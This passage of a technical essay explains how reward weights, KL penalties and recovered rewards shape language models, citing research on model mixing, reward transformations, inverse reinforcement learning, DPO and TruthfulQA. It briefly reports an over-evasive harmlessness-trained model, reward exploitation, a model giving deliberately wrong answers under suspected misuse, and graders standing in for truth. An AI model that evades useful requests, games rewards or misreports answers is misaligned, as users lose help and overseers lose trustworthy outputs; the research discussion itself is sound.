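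Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, tested the simplest mixture, of one trained model and its reference model. The reference model is the optimum for a reward of zero, so the prediction covers this case. Giving the trained model a weight of lambda and the reference model a weight of 1 − lambda should reproduce training with beta divided by lambda. They trained a summarisation model with a beta of 0.1, then compared mixtures imitating betas from 0.2 down to 0.01 with models retrained at those betas. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts. The mixed and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even when lambda was well above 1, which extrapolates beyond both models.

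Two models can have similar win rates and still write different summaries. A smaller experiment came closer to a direct check. The reward was 0 for summaries within a certain range of lengths and −1 for all others, and Liu and colleagues found that mixed and retrained models produced similar distributions of lengths. In another task, rewriting a list of arguments without adding anything, a lambda of 5 led to copied arguments and incoherent text. A model trained at the correspondingly small beta might have exploited the reward in the same way, so this result doesn't refute the formula.

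In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of Llama-2-7B for summary quality and faithfulness, then mixed them at eleven weightings from 0 to 1. They also trained models directly on the weighted sums of the two rewards. The mixtures generally earned more reward than the models trained on the sums. In a second experiment, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as rewards, the models trained on the sums balanced harmlessness against humour better than the mixtures did.

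The first of these results is good news for anyone who wants to avoid retraining, but it differs slightly from the theorem's prediction that a perfectly retrained model should match the mixture. If the mixture gets more reward, either the retrained model fell short of its optimum or the mixture moved further from the reference model. Shi and colleagues could not measure the distance from the reference model. Their method also picks the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, so the experiments show where the product peaks but not whether the other probabilities are right.

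They also tried negative weights. One model had learned from comparisons of which answer was better, and another from comparisons of which was safer. With a weight of 1 on the first model and 0 on the safety model, the mixture's harmlessness score was −8.3. When they lowered the safety model's weight to −1, −2, −3 and −4, and raised the other weight to keep the sum at 1, the score fell to −12.0, −13.5, −13.8 and −14.9. The formula predicts a fall, and no model had been trained to be unsafe.

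A further experiment combined three models of different sizes, one of which had never been trained on preferences, so it did not meet the theorem's assumptions. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the mixture solved 45% of the coding problems, compared with 42% for the coding model alone. With nearly equal weights, it solved 22%, fewer than any of the three models solved alone.

### Averaging parameters instead

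Running several models at once takes a lot of compute. In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead use the reward weights to average the parameters of the separately trained networks, then run the single resulting network. They report good trade-offs across a variety of large-scale tasks.

The theorem doesn't cover averaging parameters, because a network's scores are not a linear function of its parameters. Shi and colleagues give the extreme case of an attention layer, which relates tokens to one another and multiplies two matrices together. Reversing the sign of both matrices leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but averaging the reversed matrices equally with the originals gives zero. Networks that start from the same reference model are unlikely to differ in this way, which may be why averaging works as well as it does. In the experiment with three equally weighted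 rewards, mixing token scores earned 12.8% more reward overall than averaging parameters. At weights of 5 and −4, the averaged network could only repeat one word.

*Conditional Language Policy* trains directly on mixtures of rewards, which takes more computation. During training, the algorithm repeatedly draws random weights, combines several sets of parameters according to those weights, and updates all the sets using the weighted reward. In tests on summarisation, mostly with a 220-million-parameter model, this method did better than *Rewarded soups* at intermediate weights. The soup did better with all the weight on one reward, because it is then just a model trained for that reward. When another language model compared summaries of 2,000 articles, the two best versions of the new method had win rates about 5 and 10 percentage points higher than the soup's.

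A version that adapted only the network's final layer was harder to steer. Although this version looks closest to the theorem because the final layer produces the token scores, all its mixtures had to share the earlier layers, and the theorem is about separately trained optimal models. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence against the product formula.

### When one component pays for another

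In the wasp example, the full instructions and the cautious answer have the same total, because 4 − 2 = 1 + 1. Training on the plain sum therefore leaves their relative odds the same as in the reference model, although most people would want a chatbot to prefer the cautious answer. If harmlessness counts double, the cautious answer totals 3 and the full instructions total 0, but an answer as dangerous as the full instructions with a helpfulness of 7 would also total 3. A weighted sum trades one property for another at a fixed rate, so enough of one can always make up for a lack of another.

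Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, propose transforming each component before adding it. For each property they choose a reference answer that is good enough, with a score of $r_i^{\text{ref}}$, and use

$$u_i(y) = \log \sigma\left(r_i(y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the logarithm of the probability that a judge prefers the output to the reference answer. Adding logarithms multiplies probabilities, so if the judgements of different properties are independent for a given output, the sum is the log-probability that the output is good enough on every property. At a beta of 1, the tilt is then the reference model conditioned on the output being good enough on every property, so the Bayesian reading is literally true in this case.

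If the good-enough answers score 0 on both properties, the full instructions have a 98% chance of being helpful enough and a 12% chance of being harmless enough, which gives a 12% chance of being both. The cautious answer has a 73% chance of each and a 53% chance of both. At a beta of 1, its odds against the full instructions rise by a factor of 4.6. However helpful the full instructions were, their chance of being both could not exceed 12%, because the chance of being helpful enough can't go above 100%. The transformation also weakens the incentive to improve answers that are already good. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference answer multiplies an output's odds by about 10 with raw rewards, but by only 1.01 with transformed ones.

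The assumption of independent judgements is a real restriction. If two graders both react to politeness, for example, the sum counts politeness twice.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless, and counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. They compared their method, a sum of transformed rewards, with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, neither trained model had much chance to exploit the graders, and they attribute the advantage there to the requirement that both properties be good. Farther away, the raw sum got worse and the gap widened.

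For a single reward, they also tested each part of the transformation separately. Subtracting the reference answer's score alone made no difference, as the theorem predicts for a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid without that subtraction made the results worse, because the curve then bends at a score of 0, which is an arbitrary point.

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its transformation from economics. The Inada conditions require that more of a good always helps, but that each extra unit helps less, with very large gains when someone has almost none. The main experiment transformed only harmlessness. Scores below a threshold of 0 counted double, and a score of $r$ above it became $\log(1 + r)$. The full instructions then total 4 − 4 = 0 and the cautious answer totals 1 +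 0.69 = 1.69. Helpfulness can still make up for harm, but more of it is needed. An equally dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 6 would total 2 and still score higher than the cautious one.

They trained the two-billion-parameter model Gemma 2B with this reward and compared it with the same model trained on the plain sum. A language model judged the comparison.

| Penalty below threshold | Logarithm above threshold | Harmlessness: wins (ties) | Helpfulness: wins (ties) |
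|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Yes | 75% (55%) | 52% (19%) |
| Not doubled | Yes | 88% (82%) | 7% (45%) |
| Doubled | No | 65% (52%) | 60% (16%) |

The win rates leave out ties. In the second row, the model had become evasive, which made it hard to fault for harmfulness but nearly useless. In the third row, doubling the penalty improved on the plain sum for both properties. The evidence for this method is weaker than the evidence for the log-sigmoid, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared it only with an equally weighted sum. A larger constant weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same gain.

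Both replies to the objection keep the sum but change its components. The log-odds are still linear in the weights, but no longer in the graders' original scores. A researcher who describes a model as maximising a weighted sum must therefore specify in advance both the components and the transformations applied to the scores.

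## Working backwards from a model to a reward

So far, the reward has come first and the model's probabilities have followed from it. Anyone who wants to know what an existing model maximises has to go in the other direction. Solving the exponential tilt for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it can be any constant. If the model and the reference model both assign every output a nonzero probability, this equation gives a reward under which the model is exactly optimal.

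### Every distribution fits

If the reference distribution is uniform, the reward is beta times the logarithm of the output's probability, plus a constant. For example, a bent coin might land heads 60% of the time. With a fair coin as the reference and a beta of 1, heads can have a reward of log 0.6 = −0.51 and tails a reward of log 0.4 = −0.92. The bent coin then has exactly the probabilities that maximise average reward minus KL divergence from the fair coin.

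A language model with random parameters, which writes gibberish, fits the description equally well, because a softmax never gives a probability of zero. So we learn nothing about a model from the claim about outputs unless we restrict what the reward can be.

### What the probabilities leave open

Even if we know that some reward shaped a model, the model's probabilities do not determine that reward. We can add one constant to all the rewards for one prompt and a different constant to all the rewards for another, and the model stays optimal. A recovered reward can therefore show which of two answers to the same prompt the model favours, but not whether it favours good answers to a prompt about wasps over good answers to a prompt about tax.

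In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how far behaviour determines the reward of a decision-maker that chooses each action by a softmax, when beta is known and the data are unlimited. The reward can still vary by potential shaping, which means choosing a number for every partial text, adding it to the reward for reaching that text, and subtracting it from the reward for whatever comes next. If a proof earns 1 when it is complete, adding 1 for a promising first line and subtracting 1 at the next step produces the same model, because a finished proof still earns 1 in total and a proof that goes wrong later still earns 0. We therefore cannot tell from the outputs whether the grader rewarded the step or the result.

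The other freedom matters when actions have uncertain results. Suppose an agent runs a test suite that passes half the time. A reward of 2 for a pass and 0 for a failure explains the agent's decision to run it as well as a reward of 1 for each run. In a project where the tests pass 90% of the time, the first reward would average 1.8 per run and the second would still be 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can imply almost anything in another that responds differently to the same actions. Plain text generation avoids this problem because adding a token to a text always has the same result.

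Beta is usually unknown for somebody else's model, which leaves the common scale of the rewards open too.

The division between reference model and reward causes more serious confusion. Suppose a user asks whether swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, and a trained model gives the true answer three times as often as the myth. Its log-odds for the true answer are 1.10. At a beta of 1, at least three histories lead there:

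| Reference odds, true answer to myth | Reference log-odds | Reward gap in favour of the true answer | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 1.10 | 3 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 3 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | −1.10 | 3 to 1 |

In the first row, the reward was higher for the true answer than for the myth. In the second, it was the same for both. In the third, it was higher for the myth, but the reference model was so accurate that the trained model still usually gives the true answer. No number of samples from the trained model can distinguish these cases.

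We can work out the reward if we have the reference model and know which model that is. A chatbot has at least two candidates, the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the base model's odds of giving the true answer rather than the myth were 1 to 1, supervised fine-tuning raised them to 9 to 1, and reinforcement learning lowered them to 3 to 1. Compared with the base model, the final model seems to have been rewarded for truth, but reinforcement learning, the only stage with a grader, rewarded the myth.

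Someone still has to divide the total reward into components. In the wasp example from the discussion of weighted sums, the reference model gave the full instructions 40% of the time, the cautious answer 40% and the refusal 20%. Suppose a trained model now refuses 90% of the time and gives each of the other answers 5% of the time. At a beta of 1, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fit these numbers perfectly with a weight of −1.79 on each. Taken literally, these weights imply that the model refuses because harmlessness lowers its reward. A single component that scores 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else fits just as well, with a weight of 3.58, and is much easier to believe.

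Three outputs have only two independent log-odds, so two components with two free weights can fit almost any change in them. More outputs help only if the components score them differently. For example, a component that rewards truth and one that rewards agreement with the grader's beliefs give the same scores on every question that the grader gets right.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers call the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision process that lacks only a reward, which developers have to supply from human data. It also points out that the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, expresses a preference for brevity. Either a reward component for shortness or a discount factor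 below 1 could therefore explain why a model writes short answers.

Inverse reinforcement learning has had this ambiguity from the start. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards under which a given way of behaving is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always among them, because it makes every behaviour equally good. To choose among the candidates, they preferred rewards that made the alternatives to the observed behaviour clearly worse, and they penalised large rewards. The exponential formula improves on this by allowing a reward of zero only if the model equals the reference model. It can do so because the sizes of the probabilities carry information about the sizes of the rewards.

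*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) raises a harder problem. People make mistakes, so explaining what someone does requires both a reward and a planner, a rule that turns rewards into actions. The same actions fit a perfect planner paired with one reward, a planner that always picks the worst action paired with the opposite reward, and a planner that ignores rewards. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because these degenerate pairs are about as simple as the correct one.

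In the exponential formula, the perverse planner has a negative beta. The chewing-gum model could have a reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the truth and a beta of 1, or a gap of 1.10 in favour of the myth and a beta of −1. This ambiguity is not a serious worry for a language model, because developers know whether their training algorithm raised or lowered reward. They know much more about the model's planner than a psychologist knows about a person's.

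The thesis *Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* stresses that inferring a reward from behaviour always requires an assumption about how the two are related, and that this assumption can be wrong. In the worked example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the popular GRPO version of the KL penalty led to probabilities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. Applying the formula in reverse to those probabilities gives rewards of 0, 0.6 and 2.4, which are in the right order but have the wrong sizes, even with the correct reference model and beta.

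### The implicit reward

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a practical use for the backwards equation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, a method usually known as DPO. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two rewards, so $Z$ cancels again. The predicted probability that a judge prefers answer *a* to answer *b* becomes

$$\sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right)$$

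where $\sigma$ is the same function that appeared in the transformed rewards. DPO adjusts the language model $\pi$ directly, to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers do not need to train a separate reward model, and the language model does not need to write anything during training.

The implicit reward is the quantity $\beta \log \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and every language model has one, whether or not its developers used DPO. Here it is for the two coding models from the start, with a beta of 0.28:

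| | Loop (passes) | Recursion (passes) | Bug (fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.58 |
| Model B | 0.50 | −0.45 | −0.58 |

For model A, the implicit reward is 1 higher for passing programs than for failing ones, which matches a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For model B, the recursive program's implicit reward is barely higher than the buggy program's. If model B was trained by reinforcement learning without a penalty, its grader gave both passing programs the same reward, so the implicit reward doesn't match the grader's rewards. The implicit reward measures how much each program's probability changed, whatever the cause.

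An output can have a high implicit reward and still be very unlikely. If training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a million, the answer's implicit reward is 6.9 times beta, but users will almost never see it.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. They trained the small model Pythia-1B with a DPO-style loss to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, but the model could not write any valid routes.

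### How well recovered rewards rank answers

A recovered reward is guaranteed to fit perfectly, so a better test is whether it ranks new answers as people would. Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary, explicit ones, which compute a score from the network's internal representation of an answer. They trained both kinds from the same six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, using the same comparisons and the same loss.

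| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
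| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. The implicit reward did worse when the wording changed but better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues do not explain the second result.

They explain the first by how the two kinds of reward model learn. Updating an explicit model affects answers with similar internal representations, which tend to have similar meanings. Updating an implicit model raises the probabilities of the particular tokens in the preferred answer, and can lower those of other tokens that would have fitted in the same places, which are often the tokens of a paraphrase. In a simplified case with one-token answers and fixed internal representations, they prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%.

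In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers reworded the replies, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%, so they almost always preferred disagreement. Someone who inspected only the original replies would have concluded that the implicit models had a reward for agreeing, when a reward for eight particular strings of tokens would have been closer to the truth.

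Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a known reward from models they had trained. They used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. Then they fitted a new reward, a linear function of the network's internal representation, to score non-toxic text above toxic text. On held-out sentences, the new reward separated the two with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

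These numbers are weaker evidence about the original reward than they seem. The researchers fitted the reward using 1,500 sentences, half of them toxic, so they had chosen in advance which property it would track. For the larger model, the recovered reward was slightly more accurate than the original, as we would expect if its information about toxicity came from the examples as well as from the model. But accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50% when the RLHF had gone badly, so the quality of the trained model did matter.

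Joselowitz and colleagues also saved the fitted reward after each of 60 rounds. Eight of these rewards for the smaller model classified sentences about equally well but scored them quite differently. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mostly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it also means the identification problem remains, since classifying sentences well does not show which reward the model was trained to maximise.

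Training a fresh model on a recovered reward is a more demanding test. For the smaller model, the original RLHF cut the probability of a toxic continuation from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For the larger model, the original RLHF cut it from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training on the recovered reward cut it to 22.3%. The recovered rewards could therefore work about as well as the originals, at least for reducing toxicity in very small models.

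### Does a base model contain a reward?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a bolder claim, that every network trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward model. They treat the writers of the training text as experts who maximise reward plus entropy, a measure of how widely their choices are spread. They then show that the network's token scores solve the corresponding inverse problem. If beta is the weight on entropy, the recovered reward for a complete answer is

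$$r(y) = \beta \log \pi(y) + V$$

where $V$ depends only on the prompt. Maximising entropy is the same as staying close to a uniform reference distribution, so this is the reward that we gave the bent coin. A network with random parameters has one too, and the derivation does not show that the reward is any good. A myth that people repeat more often than its correction will get the higher score.

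Li and colleagues accept that nobody could recover the experts' true reward even from perfect knowledge of their behaviour, but they prove a bound on errors in comparing answers. At a beta of 1, the error in the predicted probability that one answer is preferred to another is at most half the answer's length in tokens times the largest error in any token's log-probability. For 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case.

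The case for the claim therefore rests on experiments. On RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two answers, the recovered reward scored 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. It did well on chat (84.7%) and safety (91.2%), but was not much better than guessing on mathematics (56.7%) and code (53.2%). On the benchmark's hard comparisons, it scored 49.4%. The reward was recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had further training after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone would provide.

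Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own recovered reward, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The exponential tilt suggests that this gain could come from sharpening the model's existing distribution. Rewarding the reference model's own log-probability is equivalent to raising its probabilities to the power 1 + 1/beta and renormalising. At their KL penalty of 0.01, the exponent would be 101, and a perfectly trained model would almost always write the reference model's most probable solution. Accuracy would then rise whenever that solution is better than a typical one, even if the network has no hidden standard of correctness.

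Rewarding log-probability also has a side effect, which *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls triviality bias. A token's log-probability is at most zero, and reaches zero only when the token is certain, so a model can get more reward by steering towards predictable text. The proposed correction compares the specialist model that supplies the reward with a second, more general model, which in effect restores a reference model.

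### What makes the description informative

The philosopher Daniel Dennett dealt with a similar problem about beliefs and desires. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. He pointed out that we can do this even with a lectern, by supposing it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this doesn't help us because we already knew the lectern would stay where it was. The stance is useful with a chess computer, because we can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win, without knowing anything about its circuits.

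Describing a language model as a reward maximiser is informative only if the description could turn out wrong, which was not the case for the lectern. The description therefore needs few reward components relative to the number of observations. With three outputs for each of 100 prompts, a model has 200 independent log-odds. Two weights can be chosen to match two of them, which leaves 198 to test the description against. The refusing chatbot had only two log-odds on its one prompt, so the two weights were certain to fit.

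Each component also needs a definition that does not refer to the model. Otherwise the model's own log-probability could count as a component, and it would fit whatever the model did. "Passes these unit tests" meets the requirement because anyone can run the tests without looking at the model's probabilities.

The weights must then stay the same over a range of prompts stated in advance. The components can vary with the prompt, as the correct answer does, but if the weight on truth is 2 for chemistry and −1 for history, we can't predict one from the other. One experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the range may have to be narrow. The recovered reward picked the preferred answer in 76.9% of academic comparisons when the network was instructed to judge by academic standards, but in only 30.4% when the instruction was about entertainment. A description that covered both cases would need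 a component for following the instruction.

Finally, the description has to predict the model's outputs on new prompts better than rival descriptions. For example, one researcher might describe the coding models with a single component for passing the tests, and another might use a single component for containing a loop. Each picks the best weight for each model. A description's score is the logarithm of how much more probable it makes each program than the reference model does, averaged over the programs that the model being described actually writes.

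| | Score of a perfect description | "Passes the tests" | "Contains a loop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.15 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| Model B | 1.36 | 1.15 | 1.36 |

Passing the tests accounts for all of model A's departure from the reference model and 84% of model B's. Whether the code contains a loop accounts for practically all of model B's departure with the same number of weights, so 84% is a weaker result than it would seem without that comparison. A new prompt for which the version with a loop contains the bug would test both descriptions.

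*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes nearly the same score as a general measure, but compares the description with uniform guessing instead of a reference model. The measure is zero if the system's choices cannot affect the supposed goal. It still needs a restriction on goals, because if any function of the outcome could count, a coin that lands heads 99% of the time would score 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. The paper has the investigator name the variables that the goal may depend on, which amounts to requiring components defined independently of the model.

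*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) uses Bayes' rule to compare a family of hypotheses in which the system is an agent, choosing actions to reach a goal, with a family in which it is a device, simply mapping inputs to outputs. If the agent hypothesis gives each of ten observed actions a probability of 0.9 and the device hypothesis gives each 0.5, the odds in favour of an agent rise by a factor of 357. A family that could fit any behaviour gains little from fitting the observed behaviour, because its probability is also spread over all the behaviour that didn't happen. The result depends on which devices the investigator includes, though, and for a language model the obvious one is the reference model.

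Dennett went further than these measures require, holding that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block had already described a difficult case for such views, a machine that looks up a stored, sensible reply to every possible conversation. A lookup table of model A's probabilities for every prompt in the stated range would also meet all the requirements above, without ever comparing two programs or representing a test.

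## How weights decide between a true answer and a plausible one

Suppose a user asks a language model "What happens if you break a mirror?" and the model can give only two answers, "The mirror is broken" and "You get seven years of bad luck". The question comes from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post about why a model that predicts text better can give worse answers. People rarely write that a broken mirror is broken, but they often mention the bad luck.

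The answer about bad luck is false but plausible, in that it is a likely continuation of human text. A grader who wants the literal facts will mark it down, while one who believes the superstition will mark it up. A grader may also find "The mirror is broken" useless, even though it is true. Truth, plausibility and approval are therefore separate properties, and each can have its own weight.

Let the reference model give the superstition a probability of 0.8 and the true answer 0.2. The truth reward is 1 for the true answer and 0 for the superstition, with a weight of $w_T$. The approval reward is 1 for the superstition and 0 for the true answer, with a weight of $w_A$. Plausibility enters through the exponent alpha on the reference probabilities, which is 1 in the ordinary exponential tilt. The log-odds are then

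$$\log \frac{\pi^*(\text{broken})}{\pi^*(\text{bad luck})} = -\alpha \ln 4 + \frac{w_T - w_A}{\beta}$$

With an alpha of 1 and no approval term, the true answer becomes the likelier one once $w_T/\beta$ exceeds ln 4, or about 1.39.

| Truth weight / beta | Approval weight / beta | Exponent on reference | Probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
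| 2 | 0 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 32% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 15% |

When the true answer has a probability of 40%, truth has twice the weight of approval, but the superstition is still more likely because approval and plausibility both favour it. Squaring the reference probabilities subtracts another 1.39 from the log-odds of the true answer, slightly more than the 1 subtracted by the approval term. A model can therefore have a large weight on truth and still give mostly false answers.

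The weight on truth needed to get a true answer also varies from question to question. A truth weight of 2 times beta multiplies the odds of a true answer by 7.4. With no approval term and an alpha of 1, the model will usually give the true answer if the myth is less than 7.4 times as likely as the true answer in the reference model, and will usually repeat the myth if it is more likely than that. The model might look careful about medicine and careless about folklore, even with the same weight on truth for both. A test that always takes the most likely answer exaggerates the contrast, because each question's score jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

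### A low weight or a mistaken belief

A model can also give a false answer because it has the wrong information. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) give the example of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 answering "14812" when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. GPT-3 had not learned to multiply reliably, and better training on the same text could fix that. By contrast, Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is very likely under the training text. Better imitation of that text makes such answers more common.

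The formula's truth reward depends on which answer is actually true, so the formula doesn't account for the network's beliefs. On a question that nobody graded, however, the network has only its own information. Suppose that the true answer has probability $q$ of being true given this information, and that the model weighs the expected truth reward. The true answer's advantage in truth reward then falls from 1 to $q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1$.

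With no weight on truth, a model with a $q$ of 0.9 and a model with a $q$ of 0.3 would both give the true answer 20% of the time. When the truth weight is 2 times beta, the first model gives it 55% of the time and the second 10%. When the weight is 5 times beta, the first gives it 93% of the time and the second 3%. More weight on truth therefore makes a well-informed model more likely to give the true answer and a misinformed model less likely to.

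Rewording a question can show whether a model has the relevant information. Astral Codex Ten gives a hypothetical example in which the same model, asked whether it is true that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, replies that this is just a superstition. If a real model did this, ignorance would probably not explain its first answer. But the second answer would not show that truth had any weight, because text that asks whether a superstition is true usually goes on to deny it. Adding "tell me the truth" to the prompt has a similar problem. People mostly use that phrase when they suspect a lie, so lies might follow it more often than usual.

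Researchers at Anthropic reported that their model Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions when the prompt implied that the user intended to misuse the answer. These errors also need not come from wrong beliefs, because a reward component for avoiding harm could outweigh one for truth on those prompts even if the network had the right answer available.

A more direct approach is to look inside the network for patterns of activity that track the truth even when its output does not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a matching set of fine-tuned models for this purpose. Such a pattern would be evidence about what information the network has, but researchers would still have to infer the weight on truth from the answers it chooses.

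### What TruthfulQA measured

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues used it to test models such as GPT-3, which were trained to predict text and were not rewarded for truth. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

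The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. We would expect this from the formula if truth has no weight, because a larger model then only gets closer to what people write.

The way Lin and colleagues chose the questions might also explain part of the result. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which put that model at a disadvantage. But they did not select questions against GPT-Neo/J, which showed the same trend. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these versions. These two results make imitation the more convincing explanation for most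 of the false answers.

The benchmark also shows why rewarding truth alone is not enough. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, since it asserts nothing false. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. If "No comment" were a third possible answer to the mirror question, it would get the same truth reward as "The mirror is broken". Raising the weight on truth would not change the ratio between those two answers, so the developers would need another component to favour the informative one.

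The results from 2021 no longer describe current models. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), the benchmark's creators reported that the highest scorers were now often the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. We would expect this if later training had put enough weight on truth to overcome common myths, but models may also have seen the questions. In *BenchMarker* (2026), Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues searched the web and estimated that 47% of TruthfulQA appears there. Across the benchmarks they examined, models tended to score higher on questions that were online. The estimate is rough because their automatic check agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

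*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed another weakness in the original multiple-choice version. A simple decision tree could score 79.6% from patterns in the answers alone, without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded by releasing a version with one true and one false answer per question.

### Between the true and the good

So far, the reference model has stood for plausibility alone. In *Dream, Truth, & Good* (2025), Abram Demski thinks that trained models mix dreaming, truth and goodness. Pretraining produces what he calls a dream machine, which can continue any kind of text. Later training tries to make the model both truthful and good, often with the same rewards, and damages its ability to dream. For example, a chatbot asked for fiction tends to slip into its usual assistant's voice. Demski expects mixing truth with goodness to cause similar trouble.

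He proposes to train the layers separately. The base model would learn a list of numbers for each author and use it to predict that author's text. Developers would then train one special author to be as knowledgeable as possible, and another to be helpful, honest and harmless by drawing on the knowledgeable one.

A commenter on the post objects that imitating a very knowledgeable author would produce more false answers. If someone asks an all-knowing oracle how many fingers they are holding up behind their back, a plausible reply is "three", because an oracle would know. The model has no information about the number, so a guess that sounds knowledgeable will often be false.

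Another comment goes further than Demski's text and suggests that a base model learns "something inbetween" probability and what the commenter calls shouldness, which is probability multiplied by expected utility, a measure of how good an outcome is. If utilities are positive, shouldness is an exponential tilt of probability, with the logarithm of expected utility as the reward and a beta of 1. A base model that learned something in between would already contain part of that reward.

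In the mirror example, the superstition's 80% would then reflect both how many writers believe in the bad luck and how many just like to mention it. The comment offers no test of this idea. If it is right, measuring a chatbot's weights relative to its base model will miss the preferences that the base model learned from its training text.

### When a grader stands in for truth

The mirror calculation assumed a reward for truth itself, but training can use only somebody's judgement of what is true. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if an answer is true and $G(y)$ be 1 if the grader believes it is true. If the two agree on every answer in training, then

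$$w_T T(y) + w_G G(y) = (w_T + w_G)\, T(y)$$

and only the sum of the weights affects the trained model's probabilities. This is an instance of the general problem that outputs do not determine a reward, and it matters as soon as the model meets a question that the grader would get wrong.

Suppose the grader knows that the mirror superstition is false but believes that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, which TruthfulQA counts as a misconception. Suppose also that the reference model gives each myth a probability of 80% and training included the mirror question but not the knuckle question.

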